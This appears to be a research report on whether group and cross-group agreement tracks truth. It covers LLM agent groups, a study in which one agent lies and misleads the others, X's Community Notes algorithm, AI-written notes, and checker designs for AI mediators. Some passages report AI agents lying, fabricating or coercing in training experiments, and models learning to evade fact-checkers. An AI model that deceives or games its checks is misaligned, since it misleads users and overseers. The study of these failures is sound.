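The share of human groups that ended in full agreement depends on whether one counts the roughly one-fifth of participants who never posted a message. It was 24% if their last recorded answers count and 57% if only people who posted count. The fairest comparison is probably between the 45 groups in which everyone posted and the agents that replayed them. Full agreement occurred in 51.1% of these human groups, compared with 85.2% of the agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the main results, but another method, which used the answers people actually submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the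 same gaps.

Shao also gave the agents a version of the task that replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". The logic stayed the same, but the famous puzzle was harder for a model to recognise. The next table covers all 100 groups and counts people's last recorded answers.

| Group and task | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer | Share of agreements that were right |
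|---|---|---|---|
| People, original task | 11% | 13% | 46% |
| Chat mode, original task | 54% | 32% | 63% |
| Reasoning mode, original task | 84% | 12% | 88% |
| Chat mode, reworded task | 37% | 43% | 46% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded task | 25% | 74% | 25% |

In reasoning mode, the agents agreed in almost every group on both versions of the task. The answer they agreed on was right 88% of the time on the original and 25% on the reworded version, so an observer could not have told from their agreement alone how likely the answer was to be right. No people did the reworded task, so nobody knows whether it would have misled them too.

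In another control, agents worked on the original task without seeing one another's messages. In chat mode, 31% of these groups agreed, and 85% of the agreements were right. When agents could see the messages, 87% of groups agreed, and 63% of the agreements were right. Discussion raised the share of all groups that agreed on the right answer from about 26% to 55%, but it made agreement weaker evidence of correctness, as expected from Condorcet's theorem when judgements stop being independent.

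These results come from one model family and one puzzle, apart from a check with Qwen3-14B, which also agreed more often than people did. In a small classroom discussion of AI-assisted hiring, a topic with no right answer, the agents converged less than the students did. On this evidence, AI groups are an unreliable substitute for people when testing how much a group would agree.

### What one false witness does to a group

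Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, studied groups that could find the truth only by combining what their members had seen. They wrote 120 stories in which an object moves from place to place. Each of five agents saw only some of the moves, and the group had to work out where the object ended up. They ran every story with groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok 4.5, models released in 2026.

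When all the agents were honest, they pooled their evidence quite well. Before they communicated, no group had a majority for the right place, and most agents said they didn't know. After they shared what they had seen and discussed it for three rounds, 72.5% of the groups had a correct majority. This gives some reason to hope that AI agents would combine scattered facts better than the people in hidden profile experiments. However, these agents had instructions to build timelines and look for conflicts, and they had no initial preference to defend.

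The researchers then made one of the two agents that had seen the object's final location lie about it. The share of groups in which a majority of the other four agents chose the correct location fell to 14.2%. In about half of the groups that failed, the majority chose the false location, and in the rest the agents failed to agree. The second witness still told the truth, and the other four agents mentioned the two accounts about equally often. But 70.7% of these four agents' statements in the last round endorsed the liar's location, while 25.4% endorsed the honest witness's.

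The loss of a witness doesn't explain this. In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, 93 of 120 groups still reached a correct majority when the key witness left without giving evidence, but only 37 did when the witness told the lie once and then left. Honest agents kept repeating the false account after the witness had gone.

The agents may not have reasoned badly. In a third of the stories, the liar invented an extra move at the end, and lies did the most damage in those stories. An honest witness who left after seeing the object arrive in the kitchen can't rule out that someone moved it later, so the lie fits everything else the group knows. Agreement does little to protect a group against a false claim that only one person could check. The same would be true of five residents who had to rely on one neighbour's account of the junction.

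Yan and colleagues also added three observers with no evidence of their own. When they joined the discussion, wrong majorities fell by 90% across the whole group, but correct majorities also became less common. The observers made the groups more cautious but no better at finding the truth.

### Polling many models

Asking several models the same question separately and taking the most common answer requires less computation than having them discuss it. This kind of polling avoids the problems of discussion, but it only helps if the models make different mistakes. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested polling methods on five benchmarks. Even when polling used 25 times as much computation as asking once, it did not consistently improve accuracy. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to be a later version of the same paper,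 explains that models often agree because they make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this reduces the value of extra opinions. Across ten language models acting as judges, the errors of any two had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula shows what this does. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

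n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the result is 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred such judges would be worth only about 4.6.

Replacing weak models with better ones may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more of their errors when they were more accurate or came from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger correlations among leading models, including models from different companies.

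Agreement between models can still be good evidence in some fields. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 candidate answers to each reasoning problem and a panel of different models chose among them. The panel chose better than any other method tested that didn't have access to the correct answers. On one benchmark it reached 56.7%, against 36.7% for the writer's own most common answer. The paper attributes this to the panel members making different errors. That is plausible for mathematics, where wrong answers are usually scattered over many numbers. But a popular misconception can lead every model to the same wrong answer, and consensus statements on public policy are more likely to contain misconceptions than arithmetic errors.

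### How much of this applies to AI mediators

These studies offer only indirect evidence about whether rewarding a mediator for cross-group approval makes its statements less accurate. None of them trained a mediator on that reward and then scored its statements for truth. The facilitators didn't write statements for a group to endorse, and none of the studies rewarded the agents for winning approval from opposed camps.

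These experiments do show that groups can omit important facts without being rewarded for it. The DelibTrace agents lost facts even when they were too stubborn to agree, and the groups choosing a city disregarded facts that were on their screens. If a mediator's statement leaves out something important, the mediator's training may not be the reason, and changing the reward might not fix the omission.

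The results also suggest risks in two ways of extending mediators to large groups. The first is to merge statements from many small tables in layers, which could lose facts known at only one table. In DelibTrace, the closest available test of this, between a fifth and three quarters of the critical facts disappeared in three rounds. A mediator that kept the original opinions available at every layer should lose fewer. The second is to let AI agents stand in for residents who don't have time to take part. Agents playing drivers and cyclists might agree much sooner than real drivers and cyclists would, and if one model played both groups, their agreement could just be that model's usual answer.

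A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could split the facts about a local decision among people from two opposed camps, as DelibTrace does with agents, and train one mediator on approval from the majority and another on approval from both camps. They could then count the critical facts and false claims in each mediator's statements.

### The objection that maximising agreement is not deliberation

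Some critics think that such an experiment would miss the point. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who sit apart and exchange text with a machine are not deliberating. On this view, deliberation means exploring conflicting values with other people, and much of the benefit comes from the friction that the Habermas Machine removes. Sætra points out that the trials did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand one another, and warns that the system could become a "consensus machine". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* adds that, on Volpe's reading, Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion.

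Tessler and colleagues reply that the mediator is only one part of a larger process of deliberation. They accept that the other parts are vital but assume these happen elsewhere, perhaps with the help of human moderators or separate AI systems. This answers the charge that they have confused finding common ground with deliberating. It also means that other tools could address Sætra's worry about respect and understanding. In the study by Li and colleagues, people who talked to the chatbot reported slightly more empathy for their opponents than people who reflected in writing.

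The reply is weaker on accuracy because it relies on the other parts of the process to bring out facts and correct mistakes. The Habermas Machine trials didn't include those parts, and the facilitator in the city experiment, which was designed to bring out facts, did not improve decisions. If a council combined such a facilitator with a mediator, residents might share more facts but give them too little weight, then approve a well-written statement supporting the option they had preferred at the start.

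## Community Notes and cross-group approval in public use

X, then called Twitter, began using cross-group approval in February 2022 to decide which notes its users see. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate the notes. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can study how this method has worked over several years of real disputes. By October 2026, the public record contained more than 3.1 million notes.

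X can mistakenly publish a false note or withhold a true one. Requiring broader approval should reduce the number of false notes published, but it will also hide more true ones. A system can therefore publish very accurate notes and still leave most falsehoods uncorrected.

### How the scoring works

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. It then finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings with this formula:

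predicted rating = general mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency accounts for raters who mark almost everything as helpful. Viewpoints are positions on a line with zero in the middle. The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without using political labels, and the resulting line corresponds fairly well to left–right politics.

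The basic test for publication uses only the note's helpfulness term, which must exceed 0.40, and its viewpoint, which must be between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). X also applies other checks, such as a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the final outcomes.

Suppose 40 drivers and 10 cyclists rate two notes about the dangerous junction. The drivers' viewpoint is +1 and the cyclists' is −1, the general mean is 0.3, and no rater is unusually lenient.

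| | Drivers who find it helpful | Cyclists who find it helpful | Average rating | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 40 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both notes have an average rating of 0.8. But for note B, the formula has to produce 1 for drivers (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) and 0 for cyclists (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5). The viewpoint term therefore accounts for most of the drivers' enthusiasm, and only note A passes.

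In this simplified case, a note's helpfulness is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the general mean, and it corresponds to the shared approval in the two-group model. The 10 cyclists together therefore count as much as the 40 drivers. But a note doesn't need equal support from both camps. If all the drivers and half the cyclists liked a third note, its helpfulness would be 0.45 and its viewpoint 0.25, so it would pass.

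The real calculation also penalises large helpfulness and viewpoint scores, so that a few ratings don't have too much influence. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, explain that the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's helpfulness. The penalties also pull the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, which makes these notes harder to publish. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, add that X uses five versions of the model for different regions, languages and topics, and usually locks a note's status after two weeks.

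X asks raters whether a note is helpful. They can tick reasons such as "good sources" or "incorrect", but a false note that both camps find helpful would still get a high score.

### Whether the published notes are accurate

The most direct evidence comes from *Characteristics of X (formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (JAMA, 2024), in which Allen, Desai and colleagues checked 205 notes on vaccines and found about 97% of them accurate. Allowing for sampling error, the share of accurate notes on this subject was probably between 94% and 99%.

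This is a very good result for a subject as divisive as vaccines. But there is plenty of authoritative research on vaccines to cite, so notes about breaking news might be less accurate. The figure alone also doesn't show how much bridging contributed, because the notes that X withheld may have been just as accurate.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, offer a broader but weaker check. They collected posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to fact-check in the replies. Grok judged 19,042 of them true or false. X displayed a note under 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Displayed notes always say that a post is misleading, so a note under a true post may be a mistake.

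By a rough calculation from these figures, about one in five displayed notes was under a post that Grok rated true. More than a third of those notes objected only to the framing, missing context or a detail. That leaves perhaps one in eight displayed notes that disputed the main claim of a post Grok rated true.

Some of these conflicts are probably Grok's mistakes. Wack and Warren cite research in which an older version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so even experts often can't settle such cases. Grok and the raters may share errors that this comparison would miss. The results suggest that displayed notes are aimed at false claims much more often than true ones, but this comparison can't replace a check by experts.

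Neither study shows whether bridging selects better notes than an ordinary vote. X's earlier rule published a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, sampled 80 notes from before X switched to bridging and 80 from after, and asked ten independent people to judge how helpful they were, but not how accurate. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.155). Bridging more clearly reduced coverage, leaving more notes without a verdict than the old rule did.

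### How many accurate notes stay hidden

X publishes about one note in ten. Chuai and colleagues put the share at 10.0% in data from late 2022 to mid-2024. Truong and colleagues cite a peak of 13.1% in March 2024 and a fall to 8.2% by May 2025.

A low publication rate is not in itself a failure. Some notes are wrong, some duplicate other notes, and some correct a joke. X also never displays notes whose writers judged the post *not* misleading, whatever ratings those notes receive. Wack and Warren found that they make up 19.6% of all notes. Excluding them raises the share of notes rated helpful from 8.5% to 10.6%. On posts that users had asked Grok about, raters marked these confirming notes as helpful more often than critical ones, 60.6% of the time against 50.0%. These notes may be accurate, and they stay hidden largely because of X's rule rather than disagreement between camps.

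Any count of the accurate notes that X withholds depends on someone's judgment of which notes are accurate. The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), which examined 283 misleading posts about US elections. On 209 of them (74%), X did not display an accurate note that corrected the claim, as The Independent reported. The Center counted a note as accurate if it agreed with outside fact-checkers, cited sources and explained the error, according to The Washington Times (2024).

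This figure covers only one subject during a bitter campaign, and the Center, an advocacy group, chose the posts, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to all misleading posts. Elon Musk, the owner of X, had sued the group in 2023 over its reports about the platform, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The posts included claims that the 2020 election had been stolen, which many people in one camp believed. An accurate note on such a claim pleases one camp and annoys the other, much like note B, so bridging would probably withhold it.

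Differences between topics are consistent with this explanation. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted their own version of the scoring model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes and used keywords to sort about a fifth of the notes into topics.

| Topic | Share of notes published | Average distance from the political centre |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
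| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| Guns | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

Notes on fraud pass four times as often as notes on immigration because left and right both want to know about scams. Quality may also explain some of the difference, since it is probably easier to write a good note about a fake giveaway than about a war. Either way, readers get the least help on the subjects where they disagree most. In the three days before the 2024 US election, fewer than 6% of roughly 15,000 notes reached helpful status (Mahadevan, 2024), and top-rated notes dealt with matters such as whether French has a word for "toes".

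Truong and colleagues avoided the problem of judging real notes by simulating them. They gave each of 20,000 simulated notes a true level of helpfulness and had 10,750 simulated raters respond to them honestly but imperfectly. They then ran X's code on the ratings and compared its decisions with the notes' true helpfulness. The algorithm withheld more than 40% of the notes that deserved publication in every condition they tried, and more than 80% when raters differed a lot in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

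These error rates depend on the simulation's assumptions, and the researchers assigned each simulated note a helpfulness score that was not based on facts. In a baseline test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful. The algorithm can therefore work well with plenty of data. Its main difficulty seems to be that most people rate few notes and choose which ones to rate. The simulated system also performed poorly with biased raters and deliberate attempts to distort its results.

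A shortage of ratings also explains much of the difference between languages. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. But the typical Greek note had only 19 ratings, against 37 for notes overall, and adjusting for this raised the Greek rate to 11.7%. The bigger problem for Greek readers is that contributors wrote only 1,921 notes in Greek script.

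Even a published note can come too late. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, while Bertani and colleagues report that a post on X gets half its reposts within about six hours. Earlier research found that a note attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, but one attached after 48 hours cut them by less than 10%. Waiting for a second camp to agree presumably causes some of the delay, although an ordinary vote also needs time to collect ratings.

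### Notes that disappear after publication

X keeps collecting ratings on a note after displaying it, and removes the note if its score falls too far. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 13,202 (30.2%) later disappeared. Notes on health and politics, and notes on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear.

To find out why, Chuai and colleagues compared the ratings in the four hours before and after each note appeared. They used past ratings to identify raters whose views were similar or opposed to the note writer's. After a note appeared, similar raters became more favourable and opposed raters became less favourable, and both changes were larger for notes that later disappeared. Opposed raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period. But when the researchers reran the algorithm without the ratings opposed raters submitted after display,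 scores rose more for the notes that had disappeared than for any other group of notes.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarised rating and less because of their quality. They point out that opposed raters turned against notes citing high-quality sources in particular. This is suggestive, but they did not check whether the notes that disappeared were accurate. Their argument relies partly on earlier findings that published notes are usually good, which may not be true of the 30% that later disappeared.

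Removing people's negative ratings would raise a note's score even if those ratings were justified. Suppose 18 of 20 drivers and both of the first two cyclists find a note helpful. With the general mean at 0.3 as before, the note's helpfulness term is 0.65 and X displays it. Twenty more cyclists then rate the note, and only six find it helpful. The cyclists' approval falls from 100% to 36%, the helpfulness term falls to 0.33, and X stops displaying the note. The ratings would look the same whether the later cyclists were defending their side against an accurate correction or the first two were unusual and the note never had real support among cyclists.

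Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that whether X displayed a note often depended on a few dozen very active users. About 20% of raters supplied 80% of the ratings, and the most active raters were more polarised than the rest. When the researchers removed some of these raters and reran X's code, it selected different notes for display. A system with more than a million raters can therefore have far fewer effective judges on any particular note, which makes Condorcet's argument for large groups less reassuring than the total suggests.

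### A second line of disagreement

The formula places everyone on a single line, so it can represent only one kind of opposition. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by hiding some ratings and trying to predict them. With no viewpoints in the model, the typical error was 0.377 on the scale from 0 to 1. Adding one line reduced it to 0.309 and adding a second reduced it to 0.290, while a third hardly changed it.

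The first line separates left from right. Notes on Ukraine and on COVID-19 lie furthest out on the second, and Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They had no direct measure of anyone's trust, and part of the second line may reflect region or language. But they did show that something more general than a topic is involved. They estimated raters' positions from eight other topics, without any notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine, and found that a second position still helped to predict how people would rate notes on those two subjects. (They could not confirm that this second position was the same one they interpret as trust.)

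Andreou and Sirivianos then took notes that barely divided left from right and sorted them by their distance from the middle of the second line. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of those nearest the middle and only 11.7% of those furthest out. The minimum matters because notes further out attract fewer ratings, which separately lowers their chances of being published.

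A note might cite a health agency's figures on vaccine side effects. Raters who trust the agency find the note helpful and those who distrust it don't, regardless of their politics. If half the raters on the left and half on the right trust the agency, the average rating is 0.5 in both groups. A model that places raters only on a left-right line would treat the note as one that everyone finds mediocre, although half the raters find it very helpful.

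Andreou and Sirivianos found that such notes had low helpfulness scores in both versions of the model, so X's current rule would withhold them even if the model had a second line. They also caution that some of these notes may simply be less helpful, and they leave open whether X should publish notes of this kind. X would publish fewer notes than now if it required agreement along both lines, and more if it accepted agreement along either one.

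Without checking the facts, we can't tell from the 11.7% how many accurate notes X is withholding. Distrust of an agency hides a true correction when the agency's figures are right, but it may also stop a note from repeating the agency's mistake. The result does show that the designer's choice of which disagreements count affects which notes people see. A note can get support from both parties and still fail because of a division that the model doesn't represent.

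### Rewarding raters for matching the outcome

The formula treats raters' answers as honest. But in September 2022 the platform introduced a score called Rating Impact, which gave raters a reason to predict a note's final status. The score rises when a person's rating matches that status and falls when it doesn't. New members need a score of at least five before they can write notes. Writers can lose that right if three of their last five notes are rated not helpful.

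In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed everyone's viewpoint week by week from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average distance of minority raters from the centre | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, for 1,202 established raters | 0.79 | 0.53 |
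| Average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

Raters in the minority had moved towards the majority, and people's viewpoints predicted their ratings less well than before. New arrivals don't seem to explain all of this, because people active before the change moved more than people who joined after it.

Contributors also seemed to avoid controversy. The share of posts that received a note eventually rated helpful rose for all topics, partly because the platform had relaxed its definition of "helpful". But in the 12 weeks after the change, the share rose about 9 percentage points more for uncontroversial topics than for controversial ones. The share of minority raters' activity spent on controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to that of other raters.

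Alimohammadi and colleagues explain these changes with a model in which each rater compromises between an honest opinion and the outcome they expect:

rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

In this model, ρ is the weight that people give to their own judgement, and it falls as a note becomes more controversial. Suppose a cyclist thinks a note deserves 0.9 but expects it to end up at 0.2. If ρ is 0.8, the cyclist gives it 0.76. If ρ is 0.4, the cyclist gives it 0.48 and looks neutral despite supporting the note. Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that when raters behave like this, the algorithm's estimates of helpfulness don't all settle on the true values, however many raters and notes there are. The algorithm also misclassifies people with mild minority views as members of the majority, so it undercounts opponents.

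This is a serious problem for bridging if it is happening, because opponents who copy the expected result no longer provide an independent check.

The evidence that Rating Impact caused the changes is weaker than the theory. The platform revised its rating form on 3 October 2022, according to Wack and Warren, and began showing notes to all US users that month. Bertani and colleagues found that raters' estimated viewpoints had been growing less polarised since March, well before Rating Impact existed. They interpret the trend as a sign that raters had begun to judge notes on something other than party, a more favourable explanation than conformity. However, a minority rater would move towards the centre in either case. Researchers would need to know which notes were true to distinguish these explanations, and Alimohammadi and colleagues had no outside measure of truth.

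They propose a different way of deciding whom to trust, which works in three steps:

1. Fit the usual formula to the ratings.
2. For each rater, calculate how far their ratings typically differ from what the formula predicts, given their own leniency and viewpoint.
3. Fit the formula again, and weight each rater by 1 divided by the average squared difference.

A rater whose ratings are typically 0.1 away from the prediction gets a weight of 100, and one whose ratings are typically 0.5 away gets a weight of 4. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority keeps their influence, because the formula already accounts for their viewpoint. In tests on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method predicted the following week's ratings with 5.7% lower average error and 28% lower median error than the standard method.

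The proposal removes the direct reward for conformity, but it rewards predictability, and a predictable rater need not be accurate. A driver who approves every note that favours drivers and rejects every note that favours cyclists is easy to predict. A cyclist who checks the police records and sometimes sides with the drivers as a result may be harder to predict, and the cyclist's ratings would then get less weight. The proof that these weights are the best available also assumes that raters report their honest opinions. Alimohammadi and colleagues accept that the new rule's effect on people's behaviour is a separate question.

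### AI-written notes in front of opposed raters

X now allows AI systems to propose notes, which it labels as AI-written and puts through the same ratings as human-written notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) used this feature to run a field trial from November 2025 to January 2026 on posts that users had already flagged. They used Grok-4-fast to search the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini to decide whether each post needed a note and, if so, write it. They didn't train the system on ratings, but they did design it with cross-group approval in mind, since the search instructions called for sources from across the political spectrum.

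The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. The table shows the average ratings that one of their statistical models implies, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Centre | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
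| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher than the human ones, but the difference was very small among right-leaning raters. One possible reason is that the AI system relied more on mainstream news, which these raters may trust less, though the trial did not test this. The system cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for human writers, who linked much more often to posts on X.

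Despite the better ratings, X published a smaller share of the AI notes, 13.1% compared with 18.0%. The AI system had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had slightly higher helpfulness scores, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

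These results don't show that the AI notes were more accurate, because Li and Bakker measured only ratings, the reasons raters gave, and the quality of the sources, and a note can misreport an excellent source. The AI notes' sources scored somewhat higher for factual reporting, 3.48 against 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5, but the service that rated the sources covered only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human notes' links.

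The reasons raters gave are a little more informative. Among people who did not find a note fully helpful, 24.0% marked the AI notes as incorrect and 22.6% marked the human notes as incorrect, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also about equally likely to complain that key points were missing. The AI notes did better on good sources and unbiased language. So the features that raters noticed most were ones that make a note easier to accept, and among dissatisfied raters the AI notes had no advantage on factual errors or omissions. (Because fewer people disliked the AI notes in the first place, complaints about errors may still have been rarer overall.)

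The system's most distinctive fault was correcting posts that didn't need correction. Dissatisfied raters made this complaint about 36.6% of the AI notes and 25.7% of the human ones. The system had often taken a joke or an opinion literally. It did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which it had no special tools to detect.

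Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report that eight AI bots were writing half of the notes on X. If several of those bots run on the same few models, they may make the same mistakes on thousands of posts. Raters can correct the mistakes they recognise, but recognising them takes knowledge of the subject or time to check the sources. X's notes are public, so fact-checkers could estimate how many mistakes get through. They could draw a random sample of published and withheld notes, written by people and by AI systems, and check every claim without seeing the ratings.

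## Designs that hold consensus statements to the facts

Checking notes after X publishes them would show how many mistakes get through, but readers would already have seen those mistakes. Designers of AI mediators could act earlier by adding a factual constraint, which requires a statement to meet a standard of accuracy however much approval it gets. They could inform participants before the system drafts anything, reject inaccurate drafts during selection, or attach sources and dissenting views to the finished text. So far, researchers have tested parts of such systems more than complete systems.

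### Informing people before the system drafts

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues proposed several ways to add factual support to the Habermas Machine. Organisers could provide balanced briefings, as deliberative polls do, and expert testimony, as citizens' assemblies do. An AI "expert on tap" could answer participants' questions using vetted documents or a web search, and could help each person test their assumptions before the group convenes. Participants could also write notes on one another's factual claims, with AI help to find sources, and the group would see the notes that won broad support.

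They didn't test any of this, but the two-group model suggests why it might work. Suppose a briefing helped people notice accuracy, so that each unit of accuracy raised approval by 0.75 points instead of 0.25. Selection would then lower accuracy only if the covariance between accuracy and other appeal fell below −0.75, rather than −0.25. A briefing also gives everyone the facts that only one councillor might otherwise know.

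The participants' own notes offer the least protection against shared errors, because broad support would decide which notes the group sees. An assistant limited to vetted documents is easier to audit, since someone can read every document in advance, but it can't answer questions that nobody foresaw. Tessler and colleagues also warn that an assistant could lead people to predetermined conclusions, and that coaching people one-on-one adds risks of manipulation. They worry about "cooking the books", meaning silencing minority views or taking decisions out of people's hands in the name of better deliberation.

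### Vetoes and penalties

A designer can build accuracy into the choice between drafts in two ways. Let A be a draft's predicted approval and E a checker's estimate of its inaccuracy, such as the number of false claims in it.

veto: choose the draft with the highest A among those with E ≤ T

penalty: choose the draft with the highest A − λ × E

T is the most inaccuracy the designer will tolerate, and λ is the approval that a draft loses for each false claim.

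With a penalty, an inaccurate draft can still win if its predicted approval is high enough. Suppose one draft about the junction contains a false claim and has a predicted approval of 6.5, while an accurate draft has 5. If λ is 1, the penalty lowers the false draft's score to 5.5, and it still wins. A veto with T set to zero would remove it. Only a veto is strictly a factual constraint, because no amount of approval can outweigh it.

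A veto may reject every draft, and then the system has to write more or report that it has no acceptable statement. It also makes no distinction between a draft just over the limit for inaccuracy and one that is wrong throughout. But a veto is easier to add to the Habermas Machine than a penalty. A penalty requires measuring approval and inaccuracy on a common scale, and the machine's rankings don't provide one. With a veto, a designer could remove the failing drafts before the simulated election and leave the voting rule alone.

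Designers can also use either rule in training. A penalty rewards each small improvement, whereas a veto gives the model no credit for cutting five false claims to one. With both rules, the model learns to avoid what the checker detects, so the remaining falsehoods will increasingly be ones the checker misses. In the Old Bailey experiments, penalties reduced coercive tactics more than fabrication.

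*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a selection rule with a penalty of this type:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well a statement reflects each cluster of opinion, and diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters. Erasure measures how much the statement leaves out important critiques. For each critique, the system finds the most similar clause in the statement, subtracts that similarity from 1 and multiplies the result by the critique's importance. It then adds up the results. For example, if two critiques have importance 0.8 and 0.5, and their closest clauses have similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, erasure is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.43, mostly because of the second critique. The paper also suggests vetoing statements whose total erasure exceeds a limit.

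This is one of the few proposals that penalise omission, but it counts false critiques as much as true ones and doesn't penalise leaving out facts that no participant raised.

### How much a veto could help

Suppose a mediator writes 32 drafts, of which 8 contain a falsehood, and each false draft is three times as likely to win as each true one. The 8 false drafts have a combined weight of 8 × 3 = 24, the same as the 24 true ones, so a false draft wins half the time.

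Now add a checker that removes 90% of the false drafts and 10% of the true ones. On average, 0.8 false drafts and 21.6 true ones remain. The false drafts have a weight of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the chance that one of them wins is about

2.4 / (2.4 + 21.6) = 10%

Penalising false drafts could achieve the same. If a draft's chance of winning is proportional to e raised to its score, adding 1.1 points makes it three times as likely to win relative to another draft. A checker that recognised every false draft and took 2.2 points from each would also reduce their chance of winning to 10%. But a false draft that scored 5 points above the true drafts before the penalty would still usually beat any one of them.

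A veto helps only to the extent that the checker removes false drafts more often than true ones. A checker that shares the drafting model's misconceptions might remove none of the false drafts and 10% of the true ones. The chance of a false winner would then be 53%, slightly higher than with no checker.

A veto doesn't prevent omissions, because the checker can only reject claims that are in the draft. The statement on smoking at home that left out children, from the 2022 experiment by Bakker and colleagues, could have passed a perfect check of every claim in it. A veto may even encourage vagueness, because drafts with fewer claims are more likely to pass. If each true claim has a 5% chance of failing the check by mistake, a draft with two claims passes about 90% of the time and a draft with ten passes about 60%.

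To prevent this, organisers could list the facts that matter before drafting begins, much as DelibTrace marks facts as critical, and count missing ones as well as false claims:

E = number of false claims + w × number of listed facts missing

The weight w sets how serious an omission is compared with a falsehood. Someone still has to write the list, and deciding which truths matter takes more judgement than checking whether a sentence is true.

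### How reliable AI checkers are

A mediator that writes 32 drafts in seconds needs an automated checker, and a panel of language models is an obvious choice. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested a panel of three small models on short claims from a standard fact-checking dataset. They made some of the claims false by changing a number or replacing a name.

Without references, the models often made the same mistakes. Even counting only claims that GPT-4o had recognised as false, all three models accepted 15.9% of those with a false number. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 5%. For false names, the figure was 3.1%, which is low but 18 times the rate expected from independent errors. When Zhou and Lin gave the same models a trusted reference for each claim, the models never unanimously accepted a false one.

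The next table applies their results to the worked example, assuming that each draft passes or fails on a single claim. The panel accepts a claim if at least two of the three models accept it.

| Checker and type of claim | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Chance that a false draft wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100% | 100% | 50% |
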